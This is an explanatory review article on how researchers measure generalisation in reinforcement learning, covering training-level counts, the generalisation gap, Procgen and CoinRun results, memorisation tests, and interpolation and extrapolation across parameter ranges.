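# Adjustable task complexity in simulated environments as a measure of generalisation in reinforcement learning

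## Why one score on a fixed task cannot show generalisation

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The agent acts in an environment, usually a simulation such as a video game or a model of a robot arm. An episode is one run from a starting position to an end point, such as when the agent reaches a goal or time runs out. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action from what it observes, and its return is the total reward it collects in an episode. Many environments consist of levels, which are individual instances such as a single maze or game map.

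Researchers have commonly trained an agent in an environment and then reported its average return in that same environment. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) contrast this practice with the rest of machine learning, where the test data are normally separate from the training data. An agent tested on the levels it trained on can earn a high return either by learning something that carries over to new levels, which is generalisation, or by memorising the training levels.

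### High scores from memory alone

Simulators make memorisation easy. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a simulator is a finite, deterministic program whose only noise comes from an initial random seed. If the seed stays fixed and training goes on long enough, the agent encounters all the variation that seed can produce. The extreme case is Brute, an algorithm that searches for a good fixed sequence of actions without using the state of the game. In 2015 it outscored the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games.

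That figure comes from Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018). Their paper, *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also measures the problem in a custom maze world, where the agent collects objects with positive reward and avoids those with negative reward. The return from an episode cannot exceed 2.1. They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes of three kinds, from open to tunnel-like. Agents reached the optimal training return in every condition, but their returns on unseen mazes ranged widely, and those trained on only ten mazes did badly on all three kinds.

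In a second experiment, the researchers flipped the sign of each object's reward at random in the training levels, with a probability of up to one half, and kept the flips fixed for each level. At one half, an object's appearance carries no information about its value, so agents can do well only by memorising individual levels. With small training sets, they still came close to the best possible training return. The usual precautions in Atari research, such as random starting positions or "sticky" actions that sometimes repeat the previous move, did not reliably prevent or reveal this overfitting.

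In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), agents trained on a single level of *Zelda*, a small grid game, scored near the maximum on that level but often below a random policy on others. Even agents trained on 20,000 mazes scored considerably lower on new ones in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the paper that introduced the CoinRun benchmark.

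### Contexts and the generalisation gap

The standard model of a single task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule for how likely each next state is after each action, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. Training on some levels and testing on others calls for a family of such processes. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, defined one as a tuple (C, S, A, M), in which C is a set of contexts and M assigns to each context c an ordinary Markov decision process:

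M(c) = (S, A, pᶜ(y | x, a), rᶜ(x), π₀ᶜ)

Here pᶜ(y | x, a) is the probability of moving from state x to state y after action a, rᶜ(x) is the reward in state x, and π₀ᶜ is the distribution of starting states. All members of the family share the same states and actions, and the context determines the rest. The motivating example is a website whose visitors respond differently to a page depending on their age, which does not change during the visit. In a game, the context is the seed or the set of parameter values that fixes a level. Kirk and colleagues use a variant in which the context is part of the state, may also affect what the agent observes, and does not change within an episode.

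The researcher then picks a set of training contexts, C_train, and a set of test contexts, C_test. Write R(train) for the policy's expected return over levels from C_train, and R(test) for the same quantity over C_test. If the agent gets no further training on the test levels, R(test) measures zero-shot generalisation. In Procgen, a widely used suite of arcade-style games, the standard protocol trains on 200 seeds and tests on the full range of seeds. The generalisation gap is

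GenGap = R(train) − R(test)

A large gap between training and test scores suggests memorisation. A small gap is much harder to interpret, because a policy that acts at random scores about equally badly on both sets of levels. Suppose an agent averages 95 on training levels and 80 on test levels, while a random policy averages 5 on both. The agent's gap is 15 and the random policy's is 0, so ranking by gap alone would put the random policy first. The gap also shrinks if the test levels happen to be easier than the training levels.

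For these reasons Kirk and colleagues recommend test return as the main measure and the gap as a supplement. The gap can separate agents with similar test returns, or help a user who cares more about avoiding unexpectedly poor performance at deployment than about the highest expected score. But R(test) is still an average over many levels, and an average can hide differences in performance. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found language models with almost identical average scores whose differences appeared, and widened, once the problems were sorted by difficulty.

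### Reading a performance curve

The researcher can address this problem by freezing the agent after training and varying one property of the test levels. The context can be written as c = (d, z), where d is that property, such as maze size, and z is everything else. For each value of d, the researcher generates many levels, drawing z from the same distribution each time, and records the average return. Plotting these averages against d gives a performance curve. Two hypotheses about what an agent has learned can imply the same performance on the training levels but different curves, so the researcher needs to choose a d for which the curves differ.

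In a toy example with invented numbers, three agents train on the same ten 9 × 9 mazes, which contain no loops, and each episode allows 500 steps. The first agent has memorised a route through each maze. The second has learned to search: it follows a corridor, backs out of dead ends and remembers where it has been. The third searches in the same way but can remember only 100 cells. Each entry in the table is the percentage of mazes solved.

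| Mazes | Stored routes | Full search | Search with 100-cell memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten training mazes, 9 × 9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| New, 5 × 5 | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| New, 9 × 9 | 3 | 100 | 100 |
| New, 15 × 15 | 0 | 100 | 55 |
| New, 21 × 21 | 0 | 84 | 22 |

Training scores do not distinguish the agents. On new 9 × 9 mazes, the agent that stored routes has a generalisation gap of 97 points, while both searchers have a gap of 0, so an ordinary held-out test would have been enough to identify that agent. The same test does not distinguish the two searchers, because a 9 × 9 maze has 81 cells and fits into the smaller memory. Their scores differ only on mazes too large for that memory.

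The full searcher's score drops at 21 × 21 because the episode ends too soon. Its method still works, but a reader could mistake the drop for a failure to generalise. In a maze of n × n cells without loops, n² − 1 openings connect the cells, and a searcher of this kind passes through each opening at most twice. It therefore needs at most 2(n² − 1) steps, which is 448 for a 15 × 15 maze and 880 for a 21 × 21 maze. If the researcher had raised the step limit along with the maze size, the curve would have stayed flat.

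Enlarging a maze while leaving the goal in the far corner also lengthens the path to it. In *Video Models Reason Early*, Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026) tested video-generation models on mazes whose size, obstacle density and goal position they could set separately. On 8 × 8 mazes, the success rate was 7.5% with the goal in the far corner and 62.2% with the goal in a random cell. Success fell as the path got longer and had almost no correlation with obstacle density. These results suggest that most of the extra difficulty of a larger maze with the goal in the corner comes from the longer path.

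The map-reading agent in *Teaching a Machine to Read Maps with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) comes fairly close to the toy searcher. It trained on 100 mazes from 5 × 5 to 13 × 13 and then found more than 90% of the targets in mazes larger than any of these. It could hardly have done this by storing routes. However, there is evidence against assuming that any agent with a flat curve has learned a general method.

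Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, examined a neural network that solves mazes from pictures. (It learned from worked solutions rather than from reward, but the same inference applies to reinforcement learning.) After training on 9 × 9 mazes, and with enough computing steps at test time, it solved every test maze up to 99 × 99. In all those mazes, the starting cell had exactly one open neighbour, as it had in training. When the researchers allowed the start to have several open neighbours, accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 1.00 to 0.72, and the network did even worse on mazes with loops. Its answers mostly matched those of dead-end filling, which blocks off dead ends until only the route remains, but dead-end filling would have coped with the altered starts. The results on larger mazes ruled out memorised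 routes but did not show which method the network had learned, and only varying other properties narrowed that down.

When an agent's score falls as complexity rises, the agent may have relied on a shortcut, or the levels may simply have become harder for anyone. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) avoided this ambiguity in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* by making tasks easier. Their HackAtari suite alters Atari games while they run. In one variant of *Freeway*, where a chicken must cross a road, the cars stand still. People who had practised the original games for 10 to 15 minutes did better on the variants in 13 of 15 games. Deep-learning agents mostly did much worse, and even IMPALA, the most robust of them, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15.

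*Pong* shows why this can happen. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so an agent can infer the ball's height from that paddle, and agents trained on the game do. Freezing the opponent's paddle while the ball travels towards the agent removes this cue without making the game harder. This design separates reliance on shortcuts from difficulty better than a harder test does. However, the variants have no common scale of difficulty, so they cannot give a curve of performance against difficulty. Blüml and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of a common scale also makes the size of a performance drop hard to interpret.

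### Difficulty, richness and opponent competence

"Complexity" loosely covers at least three properties that researchers adjust in these environments. Difficulty is how hard a single level is, and a difficulty setting is a value, such as maze size, that is meant to make levels easier or harder. Richness is the variety of layouts, objects, appearances, rules and goals across the whole set of levels. A thousand 5 × 5 mazes in a thousand colour schemes are a fairly rich set of easy levels, whereas one 99 × 99 maze is hard but offers no variety. Opponent competence is how well the other players in the environment play.

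Opponents could in principle count as part of the context, since they affect what happens next from the agent's point of view. Kirk and colleagues accept that the two are mathematically equivalent but leave multi-agent work out of their survey, because handling varied opponents takes different methods from handling varied environments. Opponents also merit separate treatment for a practical reason. As the *Pong* case shows, an opponent provides information as well as resistance, so a change in how it plays can worsen an agent's performance without making the game harder.

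If two of these properties change at once, a researcher cannot tell which one caused a drop in score. Suppose an agent scores 90 on small mazes with familiar wall textures and 50 on large mazes with new textures. To explain the drop, the researcher also needs scores from the two intermediate conditions. If the agent scores 88 on large mazes with familiar textures and 52 on small mazes with new ones, the new textures caused most of the drop. If those two scores are reversed, the larger size did. If both are 88, neither change matters much alone, and the drop comes from combining them. Varying only one property at a time from a single baseline would miss this third case, because the combined condition would never be tested.

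All this requires properties that can be set separately. In some environments the researcher chooses only a random seed, which determines layout, objects and appearance together. Kirk and colleagues regard this as the main weakness of purely seed-based generation, because measuring generalisation along one property then requires labelling the generated levels or taking the generator apart. Parameter-controlled generation, in which the researcher sets named properties directly, avoids this work. A performance curve on such a property also compares the agent with itself in one environment, so it doesn't need normalised return, the rescaled score researchers use to average over different environments.

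### The request for predictable scaling

*Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) argued that reinforcement learning is especially prone to overfitting its test environment, and proposed evaluating agents on many environments drawn from a distribution. This guards against agents tailored to one task, but the result is still a summary over the sampled environments, and the researcher does not control any particular property of those environments.

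In *Towards Flexible Task Environments for Comprehensive Evaluation of Artificial Intelligent Systems* (2015), Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues complained that most evaluation methods produce a single score with little qualitative insight, and that most tasks cannot easily be modified along many dimensions. Their first requirement for a better framework was that researchers be able to scale and tune task-environments (tasks together with the worlds in which agents perform them) "with predictable effects", especially when raising or lowering complexity along known dimensions. They listed eleven properties that should be tunable or supported, including randomness, how much the agent can observe, how fast the world changes on its own, and the number of other agents, which they noted can greatly affect difficulty.

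Thórisson and colleagues proposed a small description language. One example uses about twenty lines to define a task in which an agent must reach a goal on a plane. Replacing the goal's fixed horizontal position with 4 + 3 sin(t), where t is time, makes the goal swing back and forth, and another small edit delays the agent's view of its own position by one step. Such edits make it clear exactly what has changed in the environment. Their effect on difficulty may be less predictable, and the group conceded that a small change in the code can have a large effect. The language was a preliminary design, and members of the group followed it with task-building platforms, described in *FraMoTEC* (Thorarensen, Thórisson and colleagues, 2016) and *SAGE* (Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues, 2020).

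New environments appeared faster than theories of how they relate. In *A New AI Evaluation Cosmos*, Hernández-Orallo, Baroni and colleagues surveyed the platforms available by the end of 2016, including OpenAI Gym, DeepMind Lab and the Minecraft-based Project Malmo. They found an unstructured collection of tasks with no clear criteria for including a task or deciding how much weight to give it, and they called for an analysis of how similar and how difficult the tasks are.

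## Varying how many levels the agent trains on, and how random they are

The easiest property to control is the number of training levels. It takes only a generator that builds levels from seeds. A seed is a number that fixes all the generator's random choices, so the same seed always gives the same level, and a list of seeds works as a list of levels. The experiment then runs as follows:

1. Draw N seeds and generate N training levels from them.
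2. Train an agent for a set number of steps, picking one of the N levels at random for each episode.
3. Freeze the agent and measure its average return on the training levels and on levels from unseen seeds.
4. Repeat with fresh training seeds, to find out how much the result depends on which levels came up.
5. Repeat all this for larger N, ending with an unlimited supply in which practically every episode brings a new level.

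This gives two curves, R(train) and R(test), plotted against N. The distance between them at each N is the generalisation gap. Both sets of levels come from the same generator, so the test levels are no harder on average. The N at which the curves meet roughly measures how much variety that agent needs in that environment.

### CoinRun and RandomMazes

OpenAI researchers built CoinRun, a simple platform game, in 2018 for this experiment. The character starts at the far left and must reach a single coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. The coin is the only source of reward. The generator randomly picks one of three difficulties for each level, which affects the level's length and number of obstacles.

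*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* trained agents on sets of eight sizes, from 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply of levels. Every agent trained for 256 million steps with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard learning algorithm. The study ran each condition five times with new training sets and averaged each score over 10,000 episodes. It compared a small three-layer image-processing network with a larger one, IMPALA-CNN. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

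| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, test | Larger network, training | Larger network, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
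| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, the two networks did equally well on new levels, and the larger one outperformed the smaller only when there were more training levels. The small network's gap between training and test scores shrank from 32.7 points at 100 levels to 1.7 at 16,000, but about a third of that change came from a fall in its training score, which a plot of the gap alone would not show.

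Because the training budget is fixed, a larger N means that the agent repeats each level less often, as well as seeing more variety. The agent with unlimited levels played about 2 million of them, one per episode. If the other agents played a similar number of episodes, an agent with 100 levels saw each one about 20,000 times, and an agent with 16,000 levels saw each one about 125 times.

The same team ran the experiment on RandomMazes, whose mazes range from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 cells. The agent sees only the 9 × 9 patch around it and has 500 steps to reach the goal. These agents used the larger network with an added memory component, and the gap took far longer to close.

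| Training mazes | Solved in training (%) | Solved in test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 32,000 | 98.6 | 93.1 |
| 64,000 | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| 128,000 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Unlimited | 98.8 | 99.4 |

With 16,000 training levels, the larger network's generalisation gap was 0.3 points in CoinRun and nearly 12 points in RandomMazes. The team suggested that the need for memory makes generalisation harder in the mazes, but did not isolate the cause.

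At the other extreme, some control tasks need very few seeds. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau found that about ten training seeds were enough in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link arm, and about five in Thrower, where it throws a ball into a box. When they put five boxes in random places and told the agent which one to hit, it overfitted even with 100 seeds. Level counts therefore can't be compared directly across environments, since 100 levels can be plenty when a seed changes only the position of a single target but are far too few when it changes a whole maze.

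### Procgen

CoinRun became the first of the 16 games in Procgen. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced the suite so that results would not rest on one or two environments. The games include mazes, platform games and shooters, and all use the same 15 actions and 64 × 64 pixel images. In each game, the seed determines the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear. Each game has an easy and a hard setting, but these apply to the whole distribution of levels, and individual levels vary widely in difficulty under both.

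The team trained agents for 200 million steps on each of several sets, which ranged from 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost every game the agents strongly overfitted the small sets, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. In a few games the gap was small only because the agents did badly on both training and test levels.

A full sweep over N takes a lot of computing time, since one training run in one game took about 24 hours on a graphics processor. Cobbe and colleagues therefore recommended a fixed size for routine use, of either 500 levels on the hard setting or 200 on the easy one, with a shorter run of 25 million steps for the easy setting. They chose 500 because it is near the point where generalisation begins to take effect. Most later Procgen scores thus come from only one value of N, at which agents still overfit. The scores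 are useful for ranking methods, but they don't show how many levels a method would need to close the gap between its training and test scores.

### Why training scores can rise with more levels

In supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, performance on the training data usually falls as the data set grows, because there is more to fit. The small network in CoinRun followed that pattern up to 8,000 levels. In RandomMazes, however, the training score rose from 92% to 99% as the number of mazes grew, and many Procgen games showed a similar rise once the number of training levels passed a certain point.

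CoinRun-Platforms, a harder relative of CoinRun in which the agent explores a larger level for several coins, shows both effects. Agents' average score on their training levels fell from 14.0 points with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with unlimited levels. Their average test score rose throughout, from 2.2 to 8.9 to 15.9. A plausible explanation is that an agent can memorise 100 levels, cannot memorise 1,600 as well, and needs many more than that before general skills make up for what it can no longer memorise.

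Both OpenAI teams attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. An agent learns nothing useful from a level until it finds some reward there by chance. It finds rewards early in easy levels, and the skills it learns there help it reach the reward in harder ones. A larger training set gives the agent more levels from which to learn these skills, so it can improve performance even on the training levels.

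One experiment supports part of this account. In each of eight Procgen games, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a single level, chosen so that random play would almost never find a reward. After 200 million steps, the average return was 0 in all eight games, although agents make good progress when they train on many levels. Because the team chose hard levels, the result shows how severe the problem can get, but not how much of the usual rise the problem explains. A more direct test would increase N while keeping the difficulty of the levels constant.

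### Fixed sequences and added randomness

The order of levels matters too. Atari games present the same situations in the same order each time, and Cobbe and colleagues imitated this in Procgen. The agent always began on the same level, moved to the next when it succeeded, and returned to the first when it failed. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the researchers then drew levels at random, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing general.

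Agents in this experiment rarely got beyond the twentieth level, so they trained on very few levels as well as in a fixed order. The result is good evidence against training on a fixed sequence, but it does not separate the effect of the order from the effect of a small N.

Researchers have also tried adding randomness to a fixed set of levels. In CoinRun with 500 training levels, the OpenAI team sometimes replaced the agent's action with a random one during training. This improved test scores more than any of the standard remedies for overfitting that they tried, such as distorting the input images or penalising large network weights. In the maze world of Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, random starting positions during training helped only a little.

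Their test with sticky actions shows why added randomness is also poor at revealing memorisation. Agents trained on 10 mazes and agents trained on 10,000 scored about the same when tested on their own training mazes, although their scores on new mazes differed greatly. A repeated move shifts the agent by only a cell or so, and a neural network can usually recover from that. The same disturbance ruins a stored list of actions, so it exposes a program like Brute.

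### Direct tests for memorisation

A generalisation gap is indirect evidence of memorisation, and the maze experiment with randomly flipped rewards gave more direct evidence. The table compares agents trained on true rewards with agents trained on rewards that were flipped with a probability of one half. The test mazes always used the true rewards. The figures are average returns, out of a maximum of 2.1, for the best agents with a convolutional network (the usual type for images) in the most open kind of maze.

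| Training mazes | True rewards, training | True rewards, test | Random rewards, training | Random rewards, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

These agents could memorise the values of the objects in 1,000 mazes almost perfectly, and some of those in 10,000. But with true rewards, agents with the same network and the same 1,000 mazes scored 2.0 on new ones. So an agent that can memorise won't necessarily rely on memory when there is a simple rule to learn. A larger convolutional network fitted the random rewards better, scoring 1.6 in training on 10,000 mazes, and generalised just as well when the rewards were true.

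The type of network made more difference. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues compared the convolutional network with a fully connected one, which has to learn separately what an object looks like in each position. Both scored 2.1 on the 1,000 training mazes with true rewards, but on new mazes the fully connected network scored 1.6 and the convolutional one 2.0. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, which suits a game where an object is worth the same wherever it lies. Its advantage disappeared when the rewards were random.

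Zhang, Ballas and Pineau adapted the test to control tasks, which have no objects to relabel. They divided the possible states into three regions and, with a set probability, multiplied the reward in each region by a random number between −1 and 1 that stayed fixed for a given seed. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, an agent trained on one seed learned the random rewards. With 100 seeds, the agent could not memorise all the random rewards and learned the true reward instead, except when the researchers randomised every region, which left no true reward to learn.

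### Winning StarCraft battles without looking

Another test withholds the agent's observations, so its actions can depend only on the time step. Such a policy is called open-loop. If it succeeds, the environment does not require the agent to respond to what happens.

Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, applied this test to the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), then a very popular benchmark for teams of cooperating agents. SMAC consists of 14 battles from the video game *StarCraft II*. Each agent controls one unit, and the unit types and starting positions never change. The researchers trained some policies with the usual observations and others with only the time step and the agent's identity number.

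The policies without observations did worse overall, but in several battles, including one with three Stalkers and five Zealots on each side, they won as often as those with observations. Across two learning algorithms, they failed completely in only four of the 14 battles, including one in which six units must hold a narrow corridor against 24 attackers. High scores on much of SMAC were therefore no evidence that a team could react to its opponents, even though many papers had used the benchmark to compare methods for doing so.

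SMACv2, the replacement for SMAC, draws the units and starting positions at random for each episode. Ellis and colleagues confirmed that open-loop policies could no longer learn to win. Leading algorithms of the time also struggled with many of the new battles.

This test needs no held-out levels, so researchers can run it on almost any existing benchmark. However, it detects only the crudest memorisation. An agent can also memorise by recognising which level it is in and recalling what to do there, as the agents with random rewards must have done. Such an agent would fail without its observations, so the test would not detect its memorisation.

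Procgen includes a similar check, in which Cobbe and colleagues trained policies with the image masked out to find what score is trivially achievable. In Procgen's version of CoinRun, such a policy averages about 5 points out of 10, which means it collects the coin in about half the levels. The original CoinRun differs in some details, but a test score of 67% on it after training on 100 levels is probably less impressive than it looks.

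### Agents of 2025 and 2026 under the same protocol

Researchers still regularly use the 200-level version of Procgen. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), for example, trains on seeds 0 to 199 and tests on seeds from 200 upwards. Procgen's normalised return is scaled so that 1 is about the best possible score and 0 is roughly what an agent can get without skill.

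*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) reports results from a 2020 competition in which all agents trained for only 8 million steps. The winning team scored 0.61 on new levels after training on 200 levels per game, and 0.77 with unlimited levels, so restricting the number of levels lowered even the winners' score by 0.16. The organisers' PPO baseline scored 0.20 and 0.37 respectively.

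Later gains have come partly from network design. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) changed the last stage of IMPALA-CNN to average each detected feature over the whole image, which makes the network less sensitive to where an object appears. This raised test scores by 17% with 35% fewer parameters, and the biggest improvements came in games where the view does not follow the player. Convolutional networks had much the same advantage over fully connected ones in the 2018 mazes.

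Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, later redrew the same Procgen levels at different resolutions. Agents trained on 200 levels scored about 0.9 on them in most configurations. The best test score was 0.67, from a network given images of 112 × 112 pixels. That network's gap between training and test scores was 0.23 at this resolution and about 0.3 at 48 × 48 pixels. The 0.67 is not directly comparable with the 0.61 from 2020, because the newer agents trained for three times as many steps and the two studies averaged over different sets of games. But the newer agents still did clearly worse on new levels than on their training levels.

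An average over 16 games can also hide complete failures. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) compared trained agents with random play on the same levels. In *Heist*, where the player collects keys and opens locks to reach a gem, agents trained for 8 million steps solved about 29% of new levels, while random play solved about 32%. After 25 million steps, with some other training settings changed, agents solved 69% of their 200 training levels but 30% of new ones, so what they had learned did not measurably carry over.

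In the 8-million-step runs, the gap was close to zero in both *StarPilot* and *CoinRun*. On new levels, agents scored 11 times as much as random play in *StarPilot*, but in *CoinRun* they solved only 57% of levels, against 33% for random play. The gap was therefore nearly the same for a fairly capable agent and a weak one. Keshari used a small training budget and few runs per game, so these are not the best scores available, but any study can add the comparison with random play with a few minutes of computing.

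Keshari also found that the result can depend on how the agent picks its actions during the test. A trained policy gives each action a probability, and the researcher can either draw from these probabilities or always take the most likely action. In *Miner*, the same trained agents averaged 5.9 on new levels when drawing from the probabilities and 0.6 when taking the most likely action, while random play averaged 1.2. One team in the 2020 competition had a similar problem. Its agent got stuck whenever a wrong move left it in the same state, because it would choose that move again. Keshari found 11 published Procgen codebases that test on new levels, and nine of them drew from the probabilities without setting this choice explicitly in their test code.

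Outside Procgen, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varied the number of training tasks for a planning agent called Skipper and for an agent that learns without a model of its world. The agent without a model performed similarly to Skipper only when it trained on a new task in every episode. Providing that many tasks is easy in a simulator but mostly impossible elsewhere, so the number of levels a method needs is a practical measure of its quality as well as a check for memorisation.

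### What a count of levels leaves open

Varying the number of training levels, N, can show that an agent relies on the levels it trained on, but not why it fails on new ones, because a new seed changes many things at once. The agent may have got lost in an unfamiliar layout, misinterpreted unfamiliar visuals, or met a harder level.

In the resolution experiment, for example, the gap narrowed even though the levels, the rules and N stayed the same. Part of what looked like a failure to generalise to new levels was apparently difficulty in making out small or distant objects, which adding more seeds would not have revealed.

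Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, trained an agent in Banyan, their grid world, where it combines objects in the right order to make a goal object. They separately set the numbers of room layouts, object assignments and recipe structures the agent trained on. They then switched it to new examples of the same kind and recorded how far its success rate dropped at the switch.

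Increasing any of the three reduced the drop. However, only increasing the number of recipe structures clearly improved agents' performance on the original tasks after they had trained on the new ones. Seth and colleagues suggest that an agent can reuse one order of steps in any layout but needs a different order for each new structure. A thousand levels that differ in layout are therefore a different training set from a thousand that differ in structure, even though N = 1,000 for both.

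Some features never vary, whatever the seed. The coin in CoinRun is always at the far right, so an agent that looks for the coin and one that has only learned to run to the right can score the same on any number of new levels. To tell them apart, researchers have to make a change that no seed produces, such as moving the coin. C-Procgen, a later version of the suite, lets researchers set the generators' parameters, so they can vary specific properties instead of seeds.

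## Changing named difficulty parameters between training and test

Seeds have no meaningful order, so the levels generated by seeds 17 and 18 may have little in common. A researcher who controls only the seed can hold some seeds back for testing, but cannot make the test levels slightly larger or more slippery than the training levels. Kirk and colleagues conclude that in purely seed-based environments the only meaningful choice is how many levels to train on.

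Parameter-controlled generation lets a researcher change only one named value, such as friction, and trace a change in score to it. The researcher can also compare the values used in training and test to see how the levels are related. A test value for an ordered parameter, such as friction or the number of enemies, can lie between the training values or beyond them, while an unordered parameter, such as colour scheme, can only take a value that was used in training or a new one.

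### Interpolation, new combinations and extrapolation

Kirk and colleagues give the example of a task with adjustable friction and gravity. In some training levels, friction varies from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1. In the others, gravity varies from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. The agent therefore trains with low friction and with low gravity, but never with both at once. This setup allows three kinds of test.

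| Test | Examples (friction, gravity) | Relation to the training levels |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | (0.5, 1) and (1, 1) | Both values, and their combination, lie within the training set |
| New combination | (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9) | Each value occurred in training, but not with the other |
| Extrapolation | (0.2, 0.5) and (1.1, 1.5) | At least one value lies outside its training range |

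An agent may do well on interpolation but badly on new combinations. For instance, it might have learned to brake early on a slippery floor, but by a distance that is right only at normal gravity. An agent that handles new combinations but fails on extrapolation can combine what it has learned only within the range of parameter values it trained on.

The test for new combinations requires a gap in the training set. If training had covered every pairing of friction and gravity between 0.5 and 1, no combination in that range would be new. Researchers can also use a gap to make an interpolation test stricter, for example by training on friction from 0.2 to 0.4 and from 0.8 to 1, then testing at 0.6.

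The boundary between new combinations and extrapolation needs an exact definition, because two studies that use different rules could classify the same test level differently. Kirk and colleagues also describe new combinations as the points inside the convex hull of the training set, which is the smallest shape without dents that encloses it. In their example the hull is a triangle that contains only points where friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5, so it excludes (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9), their own two examples of new combinations. Those examples fit a looser rule, under which each value only has to lie within its own training range.

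### Which tests are harder

Kirk and colleagues put the types of test in a rough order, from easiest to hardest:

1. Interpolation on an ordered property, such as a friction of 0.7 after training on 0.5 to 1.
2. Familiar values of an unordered property in new combinations, such as red walls in a large maze when red walls had appeared only in small ones.
3. Extrapolation on an ordered property, such as a friction of 0.2.
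4. Extrapolation on an unordered property, such as a kind of enemy that never appeared in training.

They argue that there is no reason to expect an ordinary policy to behave correctly at values it has never encountered. It would need prior knowledge, such as experience of related environments or a network design that suits the kind of change, or it would have to adapt during the episode. The rest of the order is plausible for similar reasons. With interpolation, the agent has trained on both sides of the test value. When the test value lies outside the training range of an ordered property, the agent has trained on only one side of it, but a trend it has learned may continue, which need not be true for a new kind of enemy.

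Several other choices affect how hard any type of test is. A test is harder when more properties take new values or combinations at once. It is easier when the agent has trained on more levels, or on a wider range of the property being tested, even if the test values lie outside that range. An agent that has trained with two, four and six objects has a better chance with eight than one that has trained only with four. Extra training steps help less, because they add practice but little variety.

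This is only a partial order, so it does not determine, for example, whether a small extrapolation on one property is harder than a new combination of five. It also ranks test levels by how unfamiliar they are, and an unfamiliar level can be easy.

### Parameter ranges in control tasks

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared algorithms on six simulated control tasks, including the pole-balancing task CartPole. In MountainCar the agent drives a car up a hill, and in HalfCheetah it makes a two-legged robot run. Each task has two or three adjustable physical parameters and comes in three versions:

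- **Fixed:** every parameter keeps its default value.
- **Random:** each episode draws every parameter from a range around its default.
- **Extreme:** each episode draws every parameter from just outside that range, on either side.

In Pendulum, for example, the length and mass are both 1 by default. They vary from 0.75 to 1.25 in the random version, and from 0.5 to 0.75 or 1.25 to 1.5 in the extreme one. The researchers set the ranges by hand so that an agent trained on the fixed version would struggle on the random version and fail on the extreme one.

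They trained agents on each version for 15,000 episodes and tested them on all three. They measured the percentage of episodes in which the agent reached a goal, such as running 20 metres. Average return would have been misleading because a heavier robot uses more energy and so loses reward even if it runs just as far.

The interpolation score is the success rate of agents trained and tested on the random version. The extrapolation score is the geometric mean of the success rates in three cases: training on the fixed version and testing on the random one, training on the fixed version and testing on the extreme one, and training on the random version and testing on the extreme one. The table gives the results for PPO with a simple network without memory.

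| Task | Fixed version (%) | Interpolation (%) | Extrapolation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 100.0 | 100.0 | 86.2 |
| Acrobot | 87.2 | 72.8 | 64.9 |
| MountainCar | 100.0 | 84.1 | 90.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 96.6 | 95.0 | 38.5 |
| Hopper | 85.5 | 39.7 | 10.4 |
| Pendulum | 0.0 | 31.8 | 0.0 |
| Average | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |

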